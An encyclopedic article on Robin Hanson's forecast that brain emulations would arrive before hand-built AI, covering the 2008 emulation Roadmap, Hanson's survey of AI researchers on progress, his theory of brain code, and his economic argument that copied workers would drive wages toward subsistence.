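# Robin Hanson's forecast that brain emulations would come before AI, and the dispute over it

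## What brain emulation is and who argued about it

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a mind into a computer. Technicians would scan a particular brain in fine detail, then build and run a software model from the scan. The model should behave as the original brain would. Nobody has come close to doing this for a human, and complete wiring maps exist only for a few small animals. Since 1994 the economist Robin Hanson has argued that such copies, which he later named ems, would probably be the first machines able to take over most human work, because engineers would need far longer to design an equally capable mind from scratch. Most writers on the risks of AI expected AI to come first, though some would have been glad if Hanson had turned out right.

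### Copying a brain and building a mind

The word "emulation" comes from computing. A modern laptop can run an old arcade game if a program on the laptop reproduces, operation by operation, what the game's original processor did. The programmer must know that processor well but does not need to know how the game works. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compared copying a brain (making an "upload", in the vocabulary of the time) to porting, which means moving existing software to a new machine without redesigning it. Someone who understood the small parts of a brain and how they affect one another could copy the whole without knowing why that arrangement produces thought.

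*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a report usually known as the Roadmap, sets out what emulating a brain would require. The first step is scanning. The methods with fine enough resolution cut a preserved brain into thin slices and image each one, which destroys the original. Because a scan is static, running the emulation would also require functional models, which are rules for how each kind of neuron or synapse responds to input and changes over time, and a way to work out the right settings for each cell from the images. The computer would have to be powerful enough to hold the model and run it at a useful speed. The emulation would also need a simulated or robotic body, since people cut off from sensation and movement develop mental deficits within days.

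Sandberg and Bostrom conceded that copying a brain requires some understanding of it. Researchers must know enough about brain function to decide which data matter and to tell whether a test model is working, but they would need far less than a theory of intelligence.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, keep the 2008 report's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs. An emulation also reproduces the causes inside the original that produce those outputs, down to a level of detail the modeller chooses. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which could convincingly imitate the diarist's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would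 either find the memory or report that it had none. The diary holds too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain.

The main rival to emulation in this dispute is hand-built AI, which engineers design or train without copying any particular brain. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, calls it de novo AI. The large language models behind today's chatbots are examples, although "hand-built" fits them a little loosely, since engineers choose the network and the training procedure but the network learns most of its abilities from data. In 1994 Hanson described the alternative to uploads as people learning to program human-level intelligence directly. It is unclear how much of his reasoning applies to systems that nobody wrote line by line.

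Brain-inspired AI, or neuromorphic AI, lies between these two. Its builders borrow principles from brains in general instead of copying an individual brain. For example, if neuroscientists worked out the small circuits of the cortex and their learning rules, engineers could run those circuits as a general learning system. Sandberg and Bostrom mention this as one way partial success at emulation could help AI. Such a system might learn very capably, but it would not have any particular person's memories or character. According to Eth, brain-inspired AI requires more conceptual understanding of the brain than emulation does, but less detailed knowledge of it.

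In a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that copying brains in detail and extracting useful principles from them are two ends of a continuum. A team might start by copying a brain and learn enough along the way to build something other than an emulation.

### The 2008 Roadmap

The Roadmap grew out of a workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford University, held on 26 and 27 May 2007. The guests, who included Hanson, worked in fields such as computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. They avoided economics and philosophy and concentrated on what an emulation would require.

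What a brain emulation has to model depends on how much biological detail matters. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a scale of eleven levels from one of the participants, John Fiala. A level 1 model contains only high-level representations of information, as in classic AI. Level 2 represents whole brain regions and their connections, and level 3 the average activity of neurons or groups of neurons. Level 4 follows the firing of individual neurons and the changing state of their synapses. Level 5 adds the electrical condition of each small compartment of a cell, including its ion channels, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals. The remaining levels cover finer detail, from proteins to single molecules (level 10) and quantum interactions (level 11). Modellers working at higher-numbered levels need less theory about what the parts are for, but more data and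 computing power.

Brain emulation depends on an assumption that the Roadmap calls scale separation: there is some level below which a modeller can safely ignore the details. A computer emulator, for example, can ignore the electric currents inside a chip and track only the bits, because small variations in current do not alter the logic. In a turbulent fluid, however, what happens at the smallest scale keeps affecting the large one. Sandberg and Bostrom said that emulation would be infeasible if brains resembled turbulence in this respect. They expected the answer to come from trial and error with small pieces of nervous tissue.

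An informal poll at the workshop suggested that emulation would probably require levels 4 to 6. Two participants thought that coarser models might do. Two others suspected that early emulations would need elements from levels 8 or 9, even if later versions could manage with less. The consensus was that levels 4 to 6 would require a scan with a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres measure about 50 nanometres across or less. These judgements carry limited weight because they came from a group of invited experts at a time when nobody had emulated even a worm.

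The 2008 estimates of computing demand rose steeply across those three levels. The dates show when a million dollars would buy enough processing power to emulate one human brain in real time. The first date applies if the price of computing kept falling as fast as it had for supercomputers, and the second if it followed the slower trend for ordinary machines.

| Level | What the model adds | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year at $1 million |
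|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Firing neurons and changing synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 or 2042 |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 or 2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of chemicals in each compartment | 1,000,000 | 10²⁵ | 2044 or 2087 |

The level 6 figure shows how the method works. Sandberg and Bostrom divided the brain into 10¹⁶ compartments and allowed for 100 chemicals in each, which makes 10¹⁸ quantities to track. They assumed about 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates a second, for a total of 10²⁵ operations per second. Any of these numbers could be off by a factor of ten, but on the trends they used, that would move the date by only four to six years. Being wrong about which level of detail emulation needs would move it much further. A level 10 model, which tracks every molecule, would need 10⁴³ operations per second and would not be possible until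 2111 even on the faster trend.

The years in the table are when the hardware would become affordable, but emulation also requires a scan and a set of working functional models. With that caveat, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 was enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century. They thought the most likely constraints were computing power and funding for large automated scanning plants. They also said that AI might overtake emulation, which would remove some of the scientific and economic reasons for pursuing emulation.

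Hanson's economic argument depends on ems, working emulations of people that can do jobs. An em corresponds to what the Roadmap calls a "social role-fit emulation". Sandberg and Bostrom listed that standard but mostly left it aside and concentrated on the lower ones, up to a model whose activity resembles that of one individual brain more than any other. They remarked that filling a job seemed to require no strong metaphysical assumptions, so one can ask whether an em could work as a lawyer without settling whether it would be conscious.

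### The people and the dates

Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University. MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) mentions master's degrees in physics and philosophy, a doctorate in social science, and nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. Some of that programming was AI research. He was also a research associate of FHI, so the dispute was not simply between one institution and another.

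Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, directed FHI from its opening in 2005 until it closed in April 2024. Anders Sandberg, his co-author on the Roadmap, trained as a computational neuroscientist. The other main group worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It changed its name after its 2012 conference, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, was its best-known theorist. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman did research there, and Luke Muehlhauser ran it from 2011 to 2015.

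Hanson published his essay in 1994 in *Extropy*, a small magazine for enthusiasts of radical future technology. Little public argument followed until late 2008, when he and Yudkowsky debated at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. They argued mainly about whether an AI could improve itself fast enough to leave the rest of the world behind, but LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* also lists emulation among the subjects. Shulman contributed guest posts. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, and MIRI later collected the posts and a transcript in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*.

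Between 2009 and 2012 Salamon, Shulman and Muehlhauser discussed emulation in talks, papers and workshops. By then the discussion had moved from whether emulation was possible towards whether it would be good to have first. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compared it with other routes to machines more intelligent than people. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that ems will arrive, "sometime in the next century" as he told MIT IDE that year, and mostly describes the society they would form.

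### Three questions

People in these exchanges often didn't distinguish between three questions with different answers: which technology will come first, which would be safer if it came first, and whether anyone should try to change the order.

Hanson forecast that brain emulation would come before AI, while Yudkowsky and most of his colleagues expected AI first. Hanson told MIT IDE that he was describing a likely world, not advocating it.

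Which technology would be safer is a separate question from which would arrive first. According to Katja Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 27* (2015), Bostrom considered three supposed advantages of emulation: people already understand how human minds perform, emulations would inherit human values, and the transition might be slower. He had doubts about each. For example, people would know much less about modified emulations, and human nature is not an obviously good template. He added that a world that survived the arrival of emulations might still face a second transition, to hand-built AI. Eth was more favourable, arguing that emulations of able and ethical people, thinking much faster than the rest of us, would have a better chance of building that later AI safely. Both men considered brain-inspired AI more dangerous than either emulation or hand-built AI, because it would be nearly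 as messy inside as a brain and would lack the compassion that a copied person might have.

That ranking means that pushing for emulation could raise the overall risk even if emulation is the safest technology. As an invented example, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if emulation comes first, 30% if hand-built AI does and 50% if brain-inspired AI does, and that their chances of coming first are 5%, 80% and 15%. The overall risk is then 32%. Now suppose a large research programme doubles emulation's chance of coming first to 10%, but its by-products also raise the chance for brain-inspired AI to 25%, leaving 65% for hand-built AI. The overall risk rises to 33%.

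Bostrom called this link between two lines of research technology coupling. Eth accepted the point and favoured speeding up emulation only in ways that would not also make brain-inspired AI more likely to come first. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that nobody can reach a full emulation without first producing partial ones that AI developers could exploit. The forecast also affects the case for promoting emulation. Bostrom considered that case stronger if the two technologies would otherwise arrive at about the same time, since a modest push could then decide which came first.

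## Hanson's case that emulations would come first

Hanson thought in 1994 that engineers would probably learn to copy a mind before they could design one, though neither job was close to completion. He argued that they could copy a mind without working out how intelligence is organised, which they would have to do to design one. They would instead need detailed scans, cheap computers and good models of the brain's small parts.

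### The argument of 1994

In *If Uploads Come First*, under the heading "If A.I. Is Hard", Hanson asked what would follow if designing an intelligent system from scratch proved to be one of the hardest design tasks people face. He suspected it would, because the brain is one of the most complex systems known and people may come to understand it slowly while other technology advances. In a footnote he described this as his impression from nine years of AI research and acknowledged that many AI researchers disagreed.

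If design is that hard, computers as powerful as a brain should arrive well before anyone can program them to think like a person. Software keeps improving long after the hardware exists. Hanson's example was that a programmer in 1994 could get far more out of a thirty-year-old computer than anyone could when it was new. He thought the machines of 1994 might already be fast enough for a slow AI that interacted little with the physical world, such as a contract lawyer, but nobody knew how to write the program.

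Porting avoids the problem of the missing program, because engineers need to know the language a program uses but not its overall design. Hanson took the brain's equivalent of this language to be the behaviour of small units, which might be synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Engineers would need a model that predicts, well enough, how each unit's internal state changes as other units act on it.

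He also gave a reason for thinking that such a model exists. Ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, so a small unit has a limited number of states and a limited number of ways to affect its surroundings. Brain states are also stable, so small disturbances do not normally disrupt them much. A slight fever, for instance, does not turn one person into another. The Roadmap's later assumption of scale separation is much the same. Hanson allowed that the model might be hard to find, but he thought it extremely unlikely that the physicist Roger Penrose was right to suspect that non-local quantum gravity effects matter in the brain.

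The analogy with porting is weak in one respect, because somebody designed the old computer and probably wrote a manual for it, whereas neurons have no manual. The difficulty in porting a brain therefore lies in understanding how its parts behave rather than how it is organised, and Hanson was betting that the parts are easier to understand. That bet has some support, since a brain has far fewer kinds of cell than it has cells, and researchers can test a model of one kind against living tissue without a theory of thought.

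A copy made in this way would be hard to improve. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, presented at a conference in 2012, Hanson described an early emulation as "a big opaque black box". Its owner could run it or leave it switched off, but could not pull out the musical part and use it alone, or merge two copies that had diverged. He accepted that such changes might become possible later.

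Hanson's last premise is that uploads could earn money. He thought that an upload with very crude artificial fingers and eyes could earn a living by writing novels or doing mathematics, and that better robot bodies or virtual reality would open most other trades. He expected some people to agree to become uploads even if the scan destroyed their brains. Investors could recover their costs from the uploads' work, and once they began to do so, the number of uploads would rise quickly and wages would fall.

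This premise depends on the first one. Hanson wrote that uploads should be productive workers "without A.I.", since an upload lawyer would have little work if a hand-built machine could already draft contracts. He expected people in the meantime to surround themselves with computer agents, information banks and other aids, but he assumed these would accomplish much less without a human brain involved, so labour would stay valuable until uploads arrived.

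The profit motive seems a weaker reason to expect emulations first than Hanson's other premises. A company that built AI able to do a human's job would earn about as much money, so the potential profit attracts investors to both routes. AI developers can also sell less capable systems along the way. Hanson expected most models that fell slightly short of a working upload to go crazy or attempt suicide, because they would get important details wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion. If he was right, investors in emulation might have no worker to rent out until nearly everything worked.

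### From "rather likely" to "a good guess"

In 1994, Hanson did not say when emulations would arrive. He called the scenario "rather likely" but concluded only that people "may" learn to model small brain units before they learn to make human-level AI. He advised readers who might live to see uploads to diversify their wealth beyond their own earning power, and noted that the same precaution would make sense if AI came first. In the 2012 talk, he set aside feasibility and timing.

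By the time of *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) was forecasting that brain emulations would likely bring the next era after foraging, farming and industry, sometime in the next century or so. Most of the book is still conditional, but he gave a reason for expecting emulations first. At the rate other kinds of AI had been progressing, he wrote, they would be less than halfway to human-level abilities when emulations arrived.

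His statements from these years agree fairly closely on dates:

- At an MIT seminar that Klein (2016) reported in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, he said that if another transition as large as farming or industry lies ahead, emulation is "a good guess" for its source. He told Klein that it would not happen soon, but that once it appeared it could take as little as five years.
- In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he said that cheap enough computers, good enough scans and models of every kind of brain cell would all probably be available within roughly a century.
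- In the spring of 2018 the podcast host Byron Reese interviewed him. Hanson expected ems in "roughly a century or so or sooner", according to Reese, in *A Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He thought it likely that they would come before ordinary software as good as humans, which he put two to four centuries away.

*Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, dates the arrival of the three technologies to "later this century". The reviewer's paraphrase gives a slightly earlier and firmer date than Hanson's own wording.

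Fitch reported in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that Hanson put the odds of the book's forecast being completely accurate at less than one in a thousand. That figure covers every detail in the book at once, from the cooling of em cities to the habits of em managers. Ten independent predictions, each with a 50% chance, would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of all coming true. The figure is not Hanson's probability that emulations come before hand-built AI, for which he used words such as "likely".

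The source of the century estimate is less clear. In a talk about the book, Hanson said the date depends on how deep into the brain's structure a model has to go, because deeper models take longer to build and need cheaper computers. He said that even the worst case looked like a century or so. The 2008 Roadmap partly supports this, since its hardware dates for levels 4 to 6 all fall before 2090, but those dates leave out the scans and the cell models. Hanson had tried harder to measure the speed of AI progress than to date emulations.

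### What AI researchers told him

In 2012 Hanson went back to a conference on uncertainty in AI, a field he had worked in two decades before, and heard about a program that wrote one-sentence descriptions of short videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences as true and 7.9% as describing something important in the video. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson called this impressive given how hard the problem is, but asked how far the field had come in twenty years compared with how far it had to go to reach human-level abilities.

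His own guess, at least for the areas of AI that use probability, was 5–10% of the distance, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Over the next five years he put the question to researchers he met at conferences, workshops and private events, and added their answers to the post. AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, collected the answers in a table, *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), which lists fourteen people by name besides the unnamed few from 2012.

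The table below gives the answers. Its last column shows how long the whole distance would take at a constant pace, which is 20 years divided by the fraction covered.

| Year | Researcher | Subfield | Covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Whole journey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A few conference attendees | Probability in AI | 5–10% | None | 200–400 years |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 400 years |
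| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 200 years |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given | Over 2,000 years |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given | 100 years |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level before the period began | Not given | Complete |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 2,000 years |
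| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early vision in humans | 5% | Slower | 400 years |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 200 years |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | Not given | 400 years |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years | 400 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | From human level to beyond it | Not given | Complete |
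| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years | 200 years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years | 400 years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 4,000 years |

The fourteenth person, Peter Norvig, gave no percentage of his own. He agreed with Cardie about language and with Faltings about constraint satisfaction. He also said that search engines had far surpassed people at finding relevant pages but still had a long way to go in answering deeper questions.

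Twelve of the named answers give a percentage for a subfield that had not yet reached human-level ability. Eight of those percentages lie between 5% and 10%, three are lower and one is higher, so 5–10% is typical. At 5% every 20 years, reaching human level takes 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years, and at 10% it takes 20 ÷ 0.10 = 200 years. With 20 of those years already past, 180 to 380 remained from 2012, so a typical subfield would reach human-level ability between 2192 and 2392. Hanson stated the result more loosely in 2012, as at least a century and "maybe a great many centuries".

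The same rates explain the claim that other AI would be less than halfway when ems arrived. In a century, or five periods of twenty years, a subfield would cover another 25–50% of the distance. The rates also mean that if ems were due in 2116, a century after the book, they could arrive 75 years late and still come before the earliest of those dates.

### How much weight the survey can bear

The sample is small and haphazard, since Hanson asked people he happened to meet. Two of the eight typical answers hardly concern a subfield of AI, because Meese studies vision in humans and Boden didn't answer for a particular field. Other surveys at the time gave very different results. In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, Grace (2015) noted that researchers who were asked directly when human-level AI would arrive tended to say thirty or forty years. She suggested that Hanson's few respondents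 might have come from slow subfields or might have been harder to impress than most.

Hanson preferred his own question to asking researchers directly when AI will arrive. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, notes of a discussion with him, gives a reason he distrusted AI researchers who say fifty years: they give different dates if the question changes to, for example, when most people will lose their jobs. That is a good reason to doubt the direct forecasts, but it does little to support his survey, which used one wording throughout. AI Impacts later asked a larger group of researchers a version of his question, along with a direct question and a series of questions about particular occupations, to avoid relying on any single framing.

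He had a better answer to the charge of selection bias. In hindsight, one can always define subfields that have made great progress, because successful lines of work grow and acquire names. He therefore asked about each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier. This avoids counting only the successful subfields, though it doesn't correct for which researchers he happened to meet. A specialist who has spent twenty years on a problem also knows better than anyone how much of it remains unsolved.

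"Human level" meant different things to different respondents. Faltings and Kautz both said that constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in drawing up a timetable) had reached human level twenty years earlier. Rossi, whose field sounds nearly the same, said that her field had covered 10% of the distance to human level and was slowing down. They may have been thinking of different tasks, or of different humans. Hanson's question also did not define what 1% of the distance is, and the extrapolation works only if each percentage point takes the same time.

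Hanson's ordering also depends on using the typical subfield. If machines must match people in every subfield before they can replace most workers, the date depends on the slowest subfields, and the wait is thousands of years. If language matters most, Cardie's 20% implies another 80 years from 2013, to 2093, which is less than the century Hanson allowed for ems. His ordering therefore follows from the middle of the table but not from its most optimistic row.

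The most serious problem is the assumption of a constant pace. Suppose a subfield covered 5% of the way to human level in its first twenty years but doubled its pace in each later twenty-year period. It would cover 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and then 80%, passing human level in the fifth period, 80 to 100 years after the start instead of 400. Hanson knew that acceleration would make the calculation wrong, so he asked about it, and up to January 2015 the answers mostly supported him. Only Dollar had reported any acceleration, in a subfield that had barely moved.

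Three of the four people Hanson added to the list between July 2015 and September 2017 said that progress had sped up within the last five years or less. In 2018 he still told Reese that the typical answer was 5–10% "with no noticeable acceleration", which was true of the list as a whole only because the early entries outnumbered the recent ones. Three people are weak evidence of a new trend, but a survey conducted this slowly would produce much the same answers if progress had begun to speed up around 2012.

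Hanson replied to Reese that bursts of excitement about AI had come every few decades, including one in the early 1960s and another in 1983 that persuaded him to leave graduate school for Silicon Valley. Each time, there were impressive demonstrations, and people said that this time was different. He saw nothing in 2018 that departed from the long-term trend, and he thought the most likely outcome was another "AI winter", a period in which interest and funding decline.

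He also qualified the idea that hardware would arrive long before software. He told Reese that he had no good reason to think existing computers were too weak for human-level AI, if people knew how to program them. But in many areas of computer science, software had improved at about the same rate as hardware, probably because researchers with more computing power can try more and larger experiments. The second premise therefore gives weaker support to an emulation-first forecast, because emulation needs very cheap computers and, if Hanson was right about experiments, the same computers would speed up the search for hand-built AI.

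The survey has no close counterpart in neuroscience. A fair comparison of the two routes would require asking researchers how far they had come in twenty years towards working models of every kind of brain cell, then applying the same arithmetic. The closest available answer is Meese's, who put progress at 5% and slowing. His figure can't be applied directly to emulation, which doesn't require a theory of vision, but it is hardly encouraging about the pace of brain science.

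### Many parts and no simple core

A view about what intelligence is underlies the survey. Reese presented Hanson with two possibilities. The founders of AI had hoped to find a few simple rules, as physicists had done for motion and electricity, but Marvin Minsky, one of those founders, later decided that the brain was more like a hundred separate tricks. Hanson called the founders' idea "a nice clean hope" and answered by citing what economists know about innovation. Yudkowsky held nearly the opposite view to Hanson's, that a few deep insights could account for much of intelligence.

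Hanson calls the issue lumpiness, meaning how much of a field's progress comes from a few very large innovations rather than from many small ones. He told Reese that, averaged over all the fields anyone has studied, most of it comes from the small ones. He took citations of academic papers as evidence that fields do not differ much in this respect, since their distribution has much the same shape in physics, biology and medicine. He readily called AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players at the board game Go, a big lump, but such lumps had appeared from time to time for seventy years, and he saw no sign that they were becoming more frequent.

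If a mind consists of a very large number of useful parts, no single discovery will supply it. A team that designs one by hand has to find or reinvent most of the parts, while a team that copies a brain gets them all at once, including those that nobody has noticed. According to AI Impacts, Hanson also concluded from the lack of big lumps that, since people don't have a good sense of how much research remains, they have good reason to think human-level AI is more than five years away.

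Small steps need not mean slow progress, because a field can move quickly through thousands of minor improvements if enough money, people and computing power go into it. Citations are also an indirect measure of progress, since they show how much researchers use a paper, not how much it adds to what machines can do. Hanson acknowledged that fields with the same pattern of citations might not have quite the same pattern of progress.

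When Reese suggested that AI might pass a threshold, as water does when it freezes, Hanson agreed that thresholds exist but said they differ from job to job. Software might become cheap enough to replace travel agents in one decade and truck drivers in another, so he expected no sudden change across the whole economy. He considered ems an exception because an em can do nearly anything a person can, so a single fall in price would make ems competitive in most jobs at once.

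### Code that evolution wrote

People sometimes suggest a short cut: studying the brain until one can extract its design and build a cleaner version. Hanson thought this would be much harder than copying the brain. In an e-mail discussion, *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) asked readers to imagine dozens of old financial programs that do similar work. The programs are badly tangled, and only their object code survives, meaning the instructions for the machine without the more readable text that the programmers wrote. He thought it would be very hard to derive a generic financial system from them, and that creating a generic brain would be the same kind of task because the human brain is tangled object code too. Rafal Smigrodzki objected that ems would be software but not much like today's software, and that reasoning by analogy is tricky.

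In a later blog post, *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, Hanson tried to explain why brains should be so hard to take apart. People manage complicated software mainly by making it modular, limiting how much each part depends on the others. When programmers need something new, they can open a blank file and write a new module. They put only limited effort into finding the best overall organisation, because the program will "rot", becoming more fragile with each change until somebody rewrites it from scratch.

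A brain takes up space and uses energy, and evolution never separated its software from its hardware, so any new ability had to fit into scarce tissue. Evolution could make room by growing more brain, deleting something old, or representing what was already there more compactly. Over a very long time, the third option favoured abstraction, in which one general system replaces several similar ones. Hanson concluded that brain code is better integrated and more abstract than human-written code, but less modular. On his account, this explains why brains tolerate local damage, why their evolved learning systems show little sign of rot, and why nobody can easily extract a small piece and use it.

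He proposed testing his theory on what he called code-cubed, code written by other programs. If his theory is right, such code should be even more modular than human-written code, worse organised and quicker to rot. He pointed to compilers, which translate a programmer's text into machine instructions. When the text changes, programmers run the compiler again instead of editing its old output. The example fits his theory but hardly distinguishes it from a simpler explanation, that running the compiler again takes almost no effort.

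The post is mainly about what happens once ems exist and both kinds of code can run on the same hardware. Hanson expected brain code to keep an advantage in broad, stable tasks that involve many other tasks, such as running an organisation, while artificial code handled narrow and fast-changing details. The theory also supports his first premise, because it implies that brains contain the results of an enormous search and that programmers, who began from almost nothing a few decades ago, are unlikely to match those results soon by writing modules.

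Hanson's argument applies less well to software that nobody writes by hand. He mentioned in passing that people generate a few parts of artificial code by statistical analysis of large datasets. A neural network trained this way has some of the features he attributed to brains. It is densely connected, hard to divide into parts that work alone, and often little affected by damage to a few of its units.

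Hanson had come close to this difficulty in August 2017, when he polled his Twitter followers about the distant future of software. *Can Human-Like Software Win?* reports that only a quarter expected human-like software to lose badly if its only rivals were the kinds people already write. Those who expected it to lose mostly imagined that new categories of software would appear. This surprised Hanson, because the reasons he had heard for human-like software losing seemed to count equally against familiar software. He concluded that his followers had only a general belief that the space of possible programs is large. But that belief is enough to cast doubt on his forecast of which comes first. His estimate of two to four centuries projects forward the methods of the previous twenty years, and a new kind of software that learned most of its parts from data need not progress at the same pace.

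## What copying workers would do to wages and growth

Factories can make machines quickly, but a new lawyer takes about twenty-five years to raise and train. If ems existed, a company could train one lawyer and run as many copies as it had computers for. Hanson concluded from this that wages would fall to roughly the cost of running an em, and that the world economy would double in weeks or months instead of years. He expected people who owned property or shares to grow rich, and people who had only their wages to lose most of their income.

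### How a few willing workers can set the wage

In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagined a contract lawyer who has become an em. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she has no strong feelings about whether more people like her exist. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson thought she might agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living, which would depend on whether it could earn enough for some minimum standard of living.

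If lawyers earn far more than that minimum, a lender can pay for a copy's computer and body, and the copy can repay the loan out of its wages and still think its life worth living. Each new copy competes with the existing lawyers, so the wage drops slightly. The copying continues as long as the wage stays above the lowest income that the em will accept.

Only a few ems need to think this way. A handful of human lawyers willing to work for very little can't undercut their whole profession, because they can work only so many hours. But an em who accepts copying could fill every job in the profession with her copies. Hanson's argument requires only that there be too many such ems for them to conspire to keep wages high. The number of lawyers would rise, but many of the earlier lawyers would lose their jobs, and copies of one person might make up a large share of the profession.

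An em's subsistence wage just covers its hardware, energy and upkeep. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for each type of job would fall to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus a share of the training cost and whatever extra payment it takes to get two productive ems to compete. The training cost would be divided among all the trained copies, so if training cost $1 million and a million copies did the job, it would add only a dollar per copy. Without a rival, a clan (all the copies descended from one scanned person) could charge well above its costs, as a software company does. The 1994 essay mentions that some clans might centralise their decisions about copying for this reason.

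Hanson expected wages to fall sooner in some jobs than in others. Early ems would lack good bodies, so programmers would lose their jobs before janitors did. Thousands of copies of one person might also do badly in trades that need a variety of ideas. People learn most jobs mainly by working beside colleagues, which would slow the first ems down. If a trade paid well but no em knew it, lenders could finance copies who intended to learn it.

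Hanson thought copying would push wages down toward subsistence, even though few capable people today would agree to work for so little. He accepted that this reluctance would limit the fall if values stayed the same, but he thought copying would change which values were common. Ems who valued life even when it was hard would accept copying at wages that others refused, so they would soon make up most of the population. This selection would work faster on ems than on humans, because a copy is ready for work immediately and starts with all of the original's values, while human children take decades to grow up and often reject their parents' values.

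Lenders would speed this up by looking for the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, since they would be the most likely to repay. But Hanson did not expect selection to make ems as poor as possible. An em who made copies just because she liked the company would have many copies for a while, but her clan would lose out to others that invested more carefully. In the long run, he expected ems to give up only the comforts that did not make them more productive. Below some standard of living, their work would suffer so much that they couldn't earn enough to maintain even that standard, so wages could not fall further.

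The argument depends on governments letting people make copies freely. James Hughes, a bioethicist who favours redistribution, attacked the scenario as a form of social Darwinism, and he and Hanson argued about it by e-mail in 2006. Hanson replied that keeping em wages far above the cost of making ems would require preventing the vast majority of ems from existing, which would take population controls far harsher than China's.

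### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose 1,000 human lawyers earn $50 an hour each, and running an em lawyer of equal ability costs $5 an hour. Competition among ems pushes the wage down to $5. The number of lawyers employed then depends on the elasticity of demand for labour, which measures how strongly employers respond to a change in the wage. With an elasticity of 2, a wage ten times lower raises employment by a factor of 10², to 100,000 lawyers. Total wages rise tenfold, from $50,000 to $500,000 an hour.

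| Elasticity | Lawyers employed | Total wages per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Before ems | 1,000 | $50,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | $500,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | $50,000 |
| 0.5 | About 3,160 | About $15,800 |

The wage falls to $5 whatever the elasticity, because the cost of running an em sets it. At an elasticity below 1, employers hire more lawyers but not enough to offset the lower pay, so total wages shrink. At 0.5, they fall to about a third of what they were.

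Even when total wages rise tenfold, no lawyer is better off financially. The ems together spend their $500,000 an hour on running costs and loan repayments, so the money goes to the owners of computers, power stations and lending firms. A human lawyer who stays in the trade also earns $5 an hour, which may not cover food and rent.

The elasticity of demand for labour could easily be low within a single trade, since a town can use only so many contracts. It is probably higher for labour as a whole, because ems can also build the factories and computers that give other ems work.

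### Complements first, then substitutes

Economists have known since at least 1821, when David Ricardo wrote about machinery, that machines able to replace workers could lower wages. Since then, wages have mostly risen. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson tried to show how both could be true, using a standard growth model with as few changes as possible.

A machine that does the same task as a worker substitutes for the worker and can lower their wage. A machine that does a different task complements the worker, and can raise their wage, if it makes the worker's own task more valuable. When factories began to mass-produce cars, the pay of car designers went up and that of saddle makers went down. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson compared tasks to a landscape with the sea rising over it. Machines do the tasks under water and people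 do the rest. A slow rise floods a few tasks at a time and makes the remaining ones more valuable. But if the water reaches a wide plateau, a small further rise floods most of the land at once. He expected ems, which could do nearly any human job, to have this effect.

The simplest version of the 2001 model has one equation for total output:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Here A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents show how strongly output depends on each. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. At first such machines cost too much to be worth building, so all labour is human. The wage is then proportional to output per person and rises as the economy grows.

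Once intelligent machines become worth building, investors can put money into either those or ordinary computers, so both must earn the same return. This ties the wage to the price of computers. If that price halves every two years, so do wages, and a wage of $50 falls to $5 in under seven years.
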